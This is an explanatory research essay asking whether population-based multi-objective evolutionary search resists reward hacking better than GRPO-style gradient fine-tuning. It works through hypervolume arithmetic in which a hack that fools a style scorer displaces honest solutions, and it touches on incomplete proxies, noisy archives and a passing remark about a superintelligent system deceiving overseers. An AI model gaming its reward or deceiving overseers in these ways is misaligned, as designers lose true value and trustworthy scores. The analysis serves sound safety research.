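# Does population-based multi-objective search resist reward hacking better than gradient fine-tuning?

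## What is being compared, and what counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an optimised system raises its score without doing what its designers meant the score to measure. In a well-known example from a boat-racing video game, a trained program drove the boat in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the course. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) opens with this example and another in which experimenters used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, but it produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

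Two kinds of optimiser produced those failures. Reinforcement learning trained the boat by adjusting a single decision rule, called a policy, towards behaviour that had scored well. Evolution produced the circuit by copying, altering and selecting from a population of candidates. Developers of language models mostly rely on gradient fine-tuning, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts one model's weights along an estimated gradient of reward. Evolutionary methods could in principle do the same job while keeping a set of different solutions. Such a set is plausibly safer, because many solutions would have to exploit a flaw in the score, not just one. But the set may simply keep the hacks alongside better solutions, where an average score hides them.

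### Scores, values and a formal definition

The proxy score is the number the search optimises. The true value is the quality the designers want, but measuring it usually takes too many resources for them to optimise it directly. Researchers in evolutionary computation call the proxy the fitness function. For a walking robot, it might be the distance covered before a fall. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field, groups some of its cases under "misspecified fitness functions". Researchers also call such cases specification gaming, because the flaw is in the task's specification.

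For a language model, the proxy is often a reward model, which is trained to predict how good people would judge an output to be. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The trainers then fit a scoring function r so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 73%. If A scores three points higher, it is 95%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the scores have no natural zero, and a score can be interpreted only by comparing it with those of other answers to the same prompt.

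The formal definition comes from Skalse and colleagues. Let P be a policy's expected proxy score and T its expected true value. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies a and b with P(a) > P(b) but T(a) < T(b), so that moving from b to a raises the proxy score but lowers the true value.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable, because no change of plan can raise the proxy and lower the true value. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. A proxy can also be hackable if it ignores differences in the rooms' values. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5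 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 and is worth 2.5, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 and is worth 3.

Skalse and colleagues prove that safe proxies hardly exist once policies can vary continuously. Their result applies to any set of policies that contains at least one policy together with every small adjustment of its action probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all the policies identically. Restricting the set to policies that score close to the best on the proxy does not help, because the restricted set also contains a policy together with all its small adjustments.

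On a finite set of policies, by contrast, some non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition missing from the original theorem, which is that the policies' patterns of behaviour must not all lie on a single line. The theorem offers little or no reassurance about evolutionary methods, even though they store finitely many solutions, because it doesn't show that the designers have picked a safe proxy. The search also considers far more candidates than it stores.

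The definition does not depend on how the optimiser moves from one policy to the next, so it applies to both gradient methods and evolution. Any advantage of a population-based method must therefore come from which policies it reaches and keeps. The paper calls the definition strict, arguably too strict. The definition counts a pair of policies even if no realistic search would find one of them, and the paper stresses that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked.

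Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before tuning. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true value than the reference policy. This definition is easier to use in experiments because it sets the reference policy's true value as a threshold.

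Policies can also exploit flawed simulators. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this exploitation the same way as reward hacking, but with two models of how the world behaves instead of two reward functions, and proves that every case of it can be recast as reward hacking. A robot controller that exploits an error in simulated physics therefore falls under the same topic as a chatbot that gets high reward through flattery.

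### One step of gradient fine-tuning

PPO, long the standard algorithm for tuning language models on human feedback, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which drops that network and compares answers with one another instead.

In each GRPO step, the current model samples a group of answers to a question, 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*, and a reward model scores each answer. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers scoring 2, 4, 4 and 6 would have advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The update then changes the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain from any one answer. GRPO also penalises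 KL divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the model before tuning. *DeepSeekMath* gave that penalty a weight of 0.04.

This arithmetic can't distinguish a good answer from one that fools the scorer, so both get a positive advantage. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that the spread of scores within a group drives the update, so a group of answers with equal scores contributes almost nothing, however many are wrong. The same must be true when every answer in a group uses the same trick and earns the same high score. The reward then stops changing the model, and only the KL penalty still pulls it back.

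Liu and colleagues give the general objective as expected reward minus a penalty, which is τ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The exact optimum multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales. With τ at 0.5, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against another by about 7.4. A trick that the reference model almost never produced therefore stays rare unless it scores very highly, but one that it occasionally produced can become dominant with only a modest lead. The penalty slows hacking, but it does not distinguish hacks from real improvements.

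GRPO computes the gradient of the model's output probabilities with respect to its weights. It does not differentiate the reward model, which only supplies a score for each finished answer. An evolutionary algorithm receives the same kind of score. GRPO and similar methods therefore do not find the reward model's errors by following the reward model's own gradient.

### One generation of SMS-EMOA

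Multi-objective evolutionary algorithms keep the scores for objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness separate. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of solutions that no other solution dominates, which are the best available trade-offs. Hypervolume measures a whole set of solutions by the volume of objective space (or the area, with two objectives) that the set dominates relative to a chosen reference point.

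SMS-EMOA, an algorithm that Beume, Naujoks and Emmerich (2006), in *SMS-EMOA*, designed around this measure, repeats a short cycle on a population of fixed size:

1. Make one new solution by randomly varying members of the population.
2. Score it on every objective.
3. Sort the enlarged population into fronts. The first front holds all the non-dominated solutions; with those set aside, the solutions that nothing left dominates form the next front, and so on.
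4. From the worst front, delete the solution whose loss would cost that front the least hypervolume.

With two objectives, the contribution of a solution in the middle of a front is the area of a rectangle whose sides are the gaps to its neighbours on each score. The algorithm therefore discards crowded solutions first and keeps isolated ones. Beume and colleagues exempt the two ends of the front from this calculation, so the solution with the best score on each objective is always kept. This rule matters a good deal when one of the two scores is flawed. With three or more objectives, the algorithm has no such exemption and recomputes the reference point in each generation from the worst current values, and a good compromise can displace an extreme solution.

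NSGA-II, an older and more popular related algorithm, makes a child from every member in each generation. It also sorts by dominance, but breaks ties within a front by crowding distance, the spacing between neighbouring scores, as *Stochastic Population Update Can Provably Be Helpful in Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2023) describes.

When a fixed-size population runs out of room, the algorithm may discard a good solution and later accept a worse one that the discarded solution would have dominated. *Not Just for Archiving* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark on which discarded solutions dominated nearly half of the final population. The common remedy is an archive, a store of solutions that the search keeps between generations. A new solution enters unless some member is at least as good on every objective, and it replaces any members it dominates. These comparisons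 use measured scores, so a hack with an unbeatable score on one objective stays in the archive at least until another solution matches that score, regardless of the hack's true value.

### One iteration of MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search looks for the best solution within each of many kinds of behaviour. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced its standard algorithm, MAP-Elites. The user chooses a performance score and a descriptor, which is a small set of features of interest. For robot designs, performance could be speed, and the features could be height and weight. The algorithm divides the space of features into cells and stores at most one solution, the elite, in each.

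After filling some cells with random designs, the algorithm picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of its elite, and measures the copy's speed, height and weight. Height and weight determine which cell the copy belongs to. The copy takes that cell if the cell is empty or its current elite is slower. The finished archive holds the fastest robot found for each filled cell, such as the fastest tall, heavy one and the fastest short, light one.

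The best argument for expecting resistance to hacking is that solutions compete only within their own cell. A robot that reaches an absurd speed through a simulator bug takes over its cell but doesn't displace the solutions in others. However, its descendants can land in other cells. Mouret and Clune count this movement among the method's strengths, since a good solution for one cell often begins as a mutated solution from a distant one. The same process can spread an exploit across the archive, and every cell selects for the proxy as strictly as a single-solution search would.

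### Three differences that tend to travel together

Comparisons of "evolution" with "reinforcement learning" usually vary several things at once. In the table, "gradients" means differentiating the tuned model's outputs with respect to its weights.

| Method | Uses gradients? | Do many solutions survive? | Do scores stay a vector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one reward | Yes | No, one policy | No, there is only one score |
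| GRPO, several rewards | Yes | No, one policy | Usually no; a weighted sum goes into the update |
| Evolution strategies | No | No, one policy | No |
| SMS-EMOA or NSGA-II | No | Yes, a population | Yes |
| MAP-Elites | No | Yes, one per cell | No; one score decides, and the descriptor only assigns the cell |

Evolution strategies are the easiest method to misclassify in this comparison. The method perturbs one model's weights many times and moves them towards the perturbations that scored well. Each step uses a population of perturbed copies, but the method discards them after the update and the run produces one policy. If evolution strategies hack less than GRPO, that is evidence about searching without gradients, or about random perturbation of weights, but not about the value of keeping many solutions.

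SMS-EMOA differs from single-reward GRPO in all three columns, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Cleaner experiments would change one column at a time, which hybrid methods make possible. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, mention variants of MAP-Elites that use gradient steps from reinforcement learning and still fill an archive. Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, train one specialist language model per objective with PPO, then evolve a population of small networks that blend the models, using hypervolume to decide which networks survive.

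### Measuring whether hacking falls or only hides

"Resists reward hacking" can mean at least three things, and a method may do well on one and badly on another.

The gap at the top is how far the true value of the solution with the highest proxy score has fallen behind that score. Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so subtracting the true value from the proxy score is rarely meaningful. A better test is whether the true value rose along with the proxy score, relative to the starting model. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern from earlier experiments in which the proxy and true rewards rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. A slow optimiser may look safe only because it has not yet reached that point, so a fair comparison matches methods on the proxy score they have reached as well as on computing time.

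The hacked share is the proportion of the kept set that scores better than a baseline on the proxy but the same or worse on true value. For a single policy, the nearest equivalent is the proportion of its sampled outputs that meet the same condition.

The delivered value is the true value of the solution someone ends up using. With GRPO that is the trained policy, while with a population it depends on who chooses and what information they have. Beume and colleagues leave the choice to a human decision maker who inspects the trade-offs after the search, whereas Kong and colleagues compute which network's measured rewards best fit a user's stated preferences. Suppose that 5 of the 100 solutions in an archive are hacks and that they have the 5 highest scores. Only 5% of the archive is hacked, but anyone who picks by score deploys a hack. Someone who can test candidates independently might find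 a good solution even if 90 of the 100 were hacks.

Here, a population reduces reward hacking if it delivers more value than a single policy would for the same effort. It disguises reward hacking if the hacked share or the average looks better but the delivered value does not improve.

All three measurements need a source of truth outside the search, which re-running the same scorer does not provide. Flageat and Cully re-test every archived solution 512 times and take the median to build what they call a Corrected Archive, which exposes solutions that were archived because of a lucky evaluation. Re-testing would not expose a reward model's consistent bias towards long answers, because all 512 scores would share that bias.

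### Deception is a different fault

Much of the enthusiasm for diversity in evolutionary search comes from deception, a problem that resembles reward hacking but is nearly its opposite. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, where the obvious move, pulling the fingers apart, achieves nothing, and the solution begins with pushing them together. A score based on how far apart the fingers are would correctly measure success but still lead the search into a dead end.

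A deceived search ends with a low score, which its designers can see, whereas a hacked search ends with a high score that they may well mistake for success. Diversity was largely a remedy for deception. Lehman and Stanley list techniques that make similar solutions compete with each other, so that the population spreads out, and others that add objectives, so that a search stuck on one can still make progress on another. They note that multi-objective algorithms are not immune to deception. Mouret and Clune also present MAP-Elites as a way to overcome deception, since it explores more widely and often finds a better overall solution than ordinary search.

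"Better" here means better by the score. If the score is sound, wider exploration only helps. If the score is flawed in some rarely reached region, a method that is good at escaping dead ends is also more likely to reach that region. Skalse and colleagues cite a case in which stronger optimisation of a simulated running robot found a cartwheeling gait that exceeded earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator.

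Lehman and Stanley proposed novelty search, which ignores the objective and rewards only behaviour unlike what came before. In their maze and two-legged walking tasks, it beat search that followed the objective. Because novelty search doesn't select for a task score, it doesn't favour behaviours that exploit one. Somebody must still decide which of the novel behaviours to use, however. In Mouret and Clune's description, the run stops once an individual performs well enough on the objective, so if the score is flawed, the run can stop at an individual that exploits it.

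## Theory: what hypervolume selection does with a flawed objective

SMS-EMOA decides which solutions to keep by how much hypervolume each adds, so its resistance to reward hacking depends on how much hypervolume a hack adds. In small cases, simple arithmetic is enough to calculate this amount. The cases below assume that the scoring error is the same every time, unlike random error, which re-testing can expose.

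### Hypervolume and one solution's contribution

Suppose that higher scores are better on every objective. For a set of solutions S and a reference point r, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, define hypervolume as

HV(S, r) = volume of { q : r ≤ q ≤ p for at least one p in S }

where the inequalities must hold on every objective and overlapping regions count once. A solution's contribution, as *Learning to Approximate* (2022) defines it, is the change in hypervolume when it joins or leaves the set:

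contribution of s = HV(S, r) − HV(S without s, r)

With two objectives x and y, the volume is an area that can be cut into strips. If x₁ to xₙ are the non-dominated solutions' scores on x in rising order, then

HV = (x₁ − r_x)(y₁ − r_y) + (x₂ − x₁)(y₂ − r_y) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)(yₙ − r_y)

Auger, Bader and colleagues (2011), in *Hypervolume-based Multiobjective Optimization*, give the mirror image of this formula, for scores that should be low.

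Researchers favour hypervolume largely because it never contradicts dominance. If one set of solutions dominates another, it also has the larger hypervolume, though this guarantee applies only to measured scores. The survey *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) notes that only hypervolume-based measures have the strict form of this property.

Auger and colleagues also point out that hypervolume selection reduces several objectives to one, which is to find the set of solutions with the largest hypervolume. The algorithm still compares individual solutions on separate scores, but it optimizes the population as a whole for hypervolume alone, which a search can hack like any other proxy.

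### A worked example

Suppose an algorithm scores solutions on accuracy and style, keeps at most three, and uses (0, 0) as its reference point. It holds A = (4, 1), B = (3, 3) and C = (1, 4), all scored correctly. Their hypervolume is 1×4 + 2×3 + 1×1 = 11.

The search then finds H, which fools the style scorer. H has measured scores of (0.5, 20) but true values of (0.5, 0).

| Solution | Measured scores | True values | Measured sum | Contribution among the four |
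|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| B | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 6 | 4 |
| C | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | 5 | 0.5 |
| H | (0.5, 20) | (0.5, 0) | 20.5 | 8 |

H contributes more measured hypervolume than any other solution, and the algorithm drops C. Measured hypervolume rises from 11 to 18.5, while true hypervolume falls from 11 to 10. This fits Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, with sets of solutions in place of policies.

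An optimiser of the plain sum of the measured scores would keep only H, whose true values add up to 0.5. The population still holds A and B, and B's true values add up to 6, but someone has to choose B. Software that chooses the solution with the highest weighted average of the measured scores won't choose B under any weighting. It chooses H unless accuracy carries more than about 84% of the weight, and above that it chooses A.

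H's contribution, 0.5 × (20 − 4), is its accuracy, measured from the reference point, multiplied by its lead over the next-best style score. A hack that ruins accuracy therefore gains little from an inflated style score. With an accuracy of 0.1, it would need a style score above 13 to displace C under hypervolume, but only above 5.9 under a plain sum. With an accuracy of 0.5, it would need slightly less under hypervolume (5) than under the sum (5.5). Hypervolume therefore rejects hacks that sacrifice nearly everything else, but is not good at rejecting those that sacrifice a moderate amount.

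SMS-EMOA is less strict about hacks than this arithmetic implies. It exempts the two ends of the front from removal, which protects any hack with a style score above 4, whatever its accuracy.

### Caps, reference points and hacks that cost nothing

Small changes to the example alter the result a good deal. The table assumes that contributions alone decide which solutions stay, without SMS-EMOA's exemption.

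| Change | H's contribution | What the population loses | What the sum optimiser picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | C | H |
| Style scores capped at 5 | 0.5 | C or H, which tie | B |
| Reference point at (0.6, 0) | 0 | H | H |
| H scores (4, 20) | 69 | A, B and C, all dominated | H |

With the cap, the sum optimiser avoids the hack, because H now totals 5.5 and B totals 6. The population may still keep H, and SMS-EMOA certainly would, because H has the best style score. A population is therefore not always safer, even when the hack has an obvious downside.

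A tighter cap works better but discards real information. With style capped at 4, C dominates H because they tie on style and C is more accurate. With a cap of 3, B dominates both H and C, so the population loses C, an honest solution whose style really was better. If the cap is above every honest score, the hack still scores highest on style. Designers therefore need to know roughly how high an honest solution can score. A cap also does nothing about a hack whose inflated score stays within the honest range.

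Moving the reference point to (0.6, 0) gives no credit for accuracy below 0.6. H then adds no hypervolume, but a hack with scores of (0.7, 20) would contribute 1.6 and push out C again. If the accuracy threshold were raised to 1, C would contribute nothing even without a hack.

The hack that scores (4, 20) is the most damaging. It matches A on accuracy and beats all three honest solutions on style, so the front shrinks to one member. An archive would delete A, B and C immediately. A fixed-size population might keep two of them until non-dominated offspring replaced them. If the hack's true style is 0, the front's measured hypervolume has risen from 11 to 80 and its true hypervolume has fallen to 0.

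Measuring several objectives protects an honest solution from a hack only while the honest solution scores higher than the hack on at least one of them. For example, if one reward model for helpfulness and another for clarity both give longer answers higher scores, padding an answer would raise both scores. Selection would then remove shorter, better answers because the padded ones dominate them.

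### Where to put the reference point

According to *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013), the choice of reference point decides which parts of the front are covered. For a straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and a reference point of (r, r), *Hypervolume-Optimal μ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions* (2021) says that r must be no higher than −1/(μ − 1) for the set of μ solutions with the largest hypervolume to include both ends. This limit is −1/3 for four solutions and about −0.01 for 100.

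Auger and colleagues proved that on some curved fronts, no reference point is far enough away to keep the ends of the front. Many had believed that a point just beyond the worst values on the front would always do so. On a front shaped like a quarter-circle, for example, the end with the best style is almost flat, so a solution that moves inwards gains accuracy while losing almost no style, and this always adds area. Hypervolume therefore has some built-in preference for compromise on smooth fronts. But that preference depends on the search finding solutions just beside the extreme one, and a hack with no such neighbours keeps its whole rectangle.

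A strict reference point can remove lopsided solutions. *APEX* (2026) describes a method for training an image generator on four rewards, which score legible text, human preference, freedom from visual defects and aesthetic appeal. The method approximates a model's hypervolume by multiplying the model's improvements over the untuned model on all four rewards, so the untuned model serves as the reference point. Training on legibility alone raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92, but the aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.32 and the score for freedom from defects fell from 4.07 to 4.06, so the model's hypervolume was 0.00.

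The untuned model is a natural threshold, and a selection rule that uses it would reject any hack that measurably lowers another score. But it would also reject models that specialize in one objective without hacking it. The legibility model may not have hacked anything, and a drop of 0.01 in a single training run could easily be noise. Kong and colleagues instead used a reference point that every candidate dominates, so it excludes none of them.

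### Dominance-resistant solutions

Researchers in evolutionary computation call a milder version of H a dominance-resistant solution. Such a solution is very bad on at least one objective but so good on others that almost nothing dominates it. *Weak Pareto Boundary* (Zheng, Deng and Wang, 2025) defines its degree of resistance as 1 divided by the probability that a randomly sampled solution dominates it. If one sample in 1,000 dominates it, the degree is 1,000.

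They trace these solutions to what they call the weak Pareto boundary. A solution on this boundary could improve on some objectives without getting worse on the others, but no solution beats it on every objective. Suppose style cannot exceed 4 and a solution scores (0.5, 4). Only another solution with a style score of exactly 4 can dominate it, and random sampling from a continuous range will almost never produce one. The first solution's degree of resistance is therefore infinite, although it is plainly a poor solution.

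A solution near the boundary is harder to dominate when more of its objectives are close to their limits. Assuming that sampled solutions spread evenly over the feasible region, Zheng and colleagues show that the chance of dominating a solution at a small distance Δ from the boundary shrinks as Δ^ν, where ν is the number of objectives that cannot improve without worsening another. Halving the distance halves the chance if ν is 1 but cuts it to a sixteenth if ν is 4. A solution that is nearly perfect on four objectives and very poor on a fifth is therefore especially hard to remove.

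Hypervolume selection usually handles these solutions well because they add very little area. In the worked example, a solution at (0.5, 4.1) would add 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, and the algorithm would drop it. Zheng and colleagues ran three algorithms 30 times each on artificial problems with three objectives, and counted the population members close to the boundary across all generations and runs. On the problem with a flat front, the hypervolume-based algorithm had about 109,000 near the more resistant part of the boundary, compared with 302,000 for an algorithm with a relaxed definition of dominance and 381,000 for one that splits the problem into many single-objective ones. The hypervolume-based algorithm also had the lowest counts on the other two problems, but it was too slow to test with four or five objectives. None of the algorithms did well in every setting.

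These results do not carry over to a hack like H. The solutions in the tests beat their neighbours by small margins on a correctly measured objective, whereas H leads by 16 on a flawed one and so adds a lot of hypervolume.

The same limit applies to relaxed dominance, which adds a fraction of a solution's other scores to each of its scores before comparing solutions. With a fraction of one quarter, C becomes (2, 4.25) and the solution at (0.5, 4.1) becomes about (1.53, 4.23), so C now dominates it. H's style score becomes about 20.1, far above that of any honest solution. Techniques that remove dominance-resistant solutions rely on an exchange rate between objectives, and a solution with a large enough scoring error survives at any moderate rate.

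### Why dominance filters less as objectives are added

Each additional objective gives another chance to detect the harm a hack does, but it also makes dominance rarer. Allmendinger and colleagues calculate that, with m independent objectives, one of two random solutions dominates the other with probability 1/2^(m−1). This is 1/2 with two objectives, 1/16 with five and 1/512 with ten. Positive correlation between objectives raises the probability, and negative correlation lowers it.

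The same effect appears in whole populations. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, give the expected number of non-dominated solutions among n random ones with d independent objectives. For large n and a fixed d, it is approximately

(ln n)^(d−1) / (d−1)!

The approximation is poor for small populations. With 100 solutions and five objectives, it gives about 19, but the correct figure is about 44. Their exact expression is n times the average of (1 − u₁u₂…u_d)^(n−1), where each u is a random number between 0 and 1. For 100 solutions, the exact expression gives the following values.

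| Number of objectives | Expected non-dominated solutions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 43.9 |
| 10 | 93.8 |

Ilienko and Jin also prove that dominance almost disappears among n solutions once the number of objectives passes about 2.885 × ln n. For 100 solutions, this threshold is about 13 objectives, at which point only about one solution on average is dominated by another. For 10,000 solutions it is about 27, so a population 100 times larger only doubles the number of objectives at which dominance stops filtering solutions.

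Real objectives are rarely independent, but Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar pattern when they enumerated every solution to small artificial problems with ten yes-or-no variables. Fewer than 5% of the solutions were Pareto-optimal with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with 20.

The first sorting step of SMS-EMOA and NSGA-II therefore eliminates very few solutions when there are many objectives. An extreme hack such as H would survive that step however many objectives there are, but with many objectives, mediocre solutions and mild hacks also survive without an outstanding score on any of them. The tie-breaking rule then decides almost entirely which solutions are kept. NSGA-II's rule prefers solutions whose scores are far from their neighbours', which favours an inflated score.

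Corne and Knowles (2009), in *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation*, compared other ways to rank non-dominated solutions on problems with five to 20 objectives. Simple variants of average ranking, which ranks the solutions on each objective separately and averages the ranks, usually did best. They were not studying reward hacking, but using ranks limits how much a hack can gain from one inflated score, because a style score of 20 counts for no more than one that barely takes first place. Among 100 solutions, a hack that came first on one of five objectives and last on the other four would have an average rank of about 80. With only two objectives the method fails, because every member of a non-dominated front has the same average rank (assuming no ties).

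### Objectives that nobody measures

In all of these cases, a hack's damage could at least show up in a measured score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when designers leave something people value out of the objective. In its model, the world has L attributes, and people value more of each, but a resource limit prevents all of them from rising together. The designers give an optimiser a fixed proxy to keep improving, and that proxy depends on only some of the attributes.

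Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value. The proof is an exchange argument. If an unmentioned attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute, and so raise the proxy, which means the state would not be final.

That alone need not be disastrous, since the lowest possible value may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is disastrous. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy then eventually pushes people's utility below any given level. Diminishing returns on every attribute, with some technical conditions, are enough to satisfy the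 first requirement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can total at most 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), no attribute can fall below 0, and the proxy is revenue plus engagement. If the optimiser shifts resources evenly, utility rises from 16 to 20 as all four attributes reach 5. Utility then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to 0. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

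The result holds for any optimisation algorithm, as they note, so an evolutionary search that fully optimised the same proxy would do no better than gradient fine-tuning. It requires that the proxy stay fixed and that optimisation run to completion. In the recommender example, a system that stopped halfway would have done a lot of good.

#### Could diversity protect an unmeasured objective?

The exchange argument still applies if a population treats revenue and engagement as separate objectives instead of adding them up. If a solution has any diversity or well-being left, converting it into revenue or engagement produces a solution that dominates the original. At full convergence, every member of the front has zero diversity and zero well-being. The members' true utility ranges from 10 at the ends of the front to 14.1 in the middle, so none of a hundred well-spread solutions would be as good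 as the starting system. An archive would have discarded the starting system early on because it scores (1, 1) on the measured objectives.

A MAP-Elites archive behaves somewhat differently, because solutions compete only within their own cells. If revenue and engagement define the cells, solutions in the cell for low revenue and low engagement leave most of the resources unspent, and selection there pushes diversity and well-being neither down nor up, so any protection is due to chance.

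Designers can do better by using a neglected attribute as the descriptor. They have to measure the attribute, but they don't have to decide how much it is worth. With content diversity as the descriptor and revenue plus engagement as the score, the archive would keep the best solution at each level of diversity. At a diversity of 5, that solution has a proxy score of 12.2 and a true utility of 17.2, which is a higher true utility than that of either the starting system or the solution with the highest proxy score. Well-being is still 0 in every cell. Anyone who picks by proxy score still gets the solution with no diversity, so the archive helps only if someone considers more than that score.

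#### The proposed remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two changes to the optimisation process. One is to make the optimiser hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge this is difficult, because the optimiser would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

The other is to let people revise the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the optimiser wastes resources, and the safest policy is then to switch it off at once. But if the optimiser takes from unmentioned attributes only what it can use, people can steer it by always including in the proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource. In the recommender example, the scarcest attributes have the highest sensitivity, so revenue and engagement are the right proxy at (1, 1, 7, 7), and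 the designers should stop once all four attributes reach 5. In general, the guarantee holds only if the optimiser moves slowly compared with the revisions.

Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If people repeatedly name the most and least sensitive attributes while the optimiser holds the rest constant, the process converges to the best achievable state. This doesn't require population-based search, but people must know which attributes matter and be able to tell how much of each is left, including those the proxy omits.

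### The case for vector rewards

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, make the most direct case that separate objectives are safer. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton had argued that maximising a single reward could be enough to produce general intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single number is too limited to express what people want and too risky to optimise.

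A weighted sum can never select a solution that lies in a hollow of the Pareto front, even if people would prefer that compromise. If B in the worked example were (2, 2) instead of (3, 3), neither A nor C would dominate it, but under every weighting at least one of them would score higher. H's inflated score puts the original B in a hollow between H and A, so a weighted sum cannot select B either. Some preferences, such as an absolute priority for one objective over another, cannot be expressed as a single number.

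They argue that people will not specify rewards correctly at the first attempt, so a safe system should make mistakes easy to find and fix. In their proposed cycle, the system learns a set of policies covering the possible trade-offs, selects one and acts on it, and an overseer then reviews the outcome. The overseer can choose a different policy without retraining, order more training if the value estimates were wrong, or add an objective that the designers missed. Adding an objective is close to the revised proxy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend.

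The worked example supports part of this argument. H looks like a great success if the record shows only its sum, 20.5. With both scores recorded, a competent reviewer would see very low accuracy alongside a style score five times the previous best, and would investigate. The reviewer could also switch to B immediately, because the population still holds it. But if the style scorer could not exceed 5, a hack with scores of (4, 5) would look like an excellent solution, and selection would have removed the alternatives because the hack dominated them.

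Vamplew and colleagues also claim that designers can predict behaviour better with several rewards than with one, but they report no experiment comparing how often the two kinds of system hack their rewards. They concede that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow, but they still expect a multi-objective system to be more transparent than a single-objective one. That transparency covers only the listed objectives, so a reviewer of the recommender's front would see the exact trade-off between revenue and engagement but not the well-being that every option had given up.

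## Experiments with noisy scores: what archives keep

Many scores vary from one test to the next. A simulated robot may start each trial with its joints in slightly different positions, and a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. An archive usually stores the score from a solution's only test and keeps whichever solution scored highest, so it collects solutions that scored well by luck along with good ones.

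Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking compares expected scores. A lucky test doesn't change a solution's expected score, so luck of this kind isn't reward hacking under their definition. The symptom is similar, though, because the recorded scores rise without any rise in the true values.

### Why the highest of many noisy scores is too high

Suppose that 100 candidates all have a true value of 0, and that each test adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each candidate's score is right on average, but the highest of the 100 scores averages about 2.5 because it is the one with the most favourable noise. The highest score averages about 1.5 with 10 candidates and about 3.9 with 10,000.

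MAP-Elites stores the highest score that any candidate has received in each cell. If 1,000 cells have each received 100 candidates, all equally good, the stored scores are about 2.5 too high on average. Averaging over the archive doesn't cancel these errors, because nearly all of them are positive. The scores add up to about 2,500, although the search has found nothing better than its first random candidate. The top score in the whole archive is the highest of 100,000 noisy scores, which averages about 4.4.

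The error is smaller when the candidates differ in true value. If their true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 100 scores averages about 3.5, and the candidate with that score has a true value of about 1.8. The selected candidate is good, but its score is about twice its true value. Late in an evolutionary search, however, most new candidates are slightly altered copies of good solutions. They differ little in true value, so most of the difference between their scores is noise.

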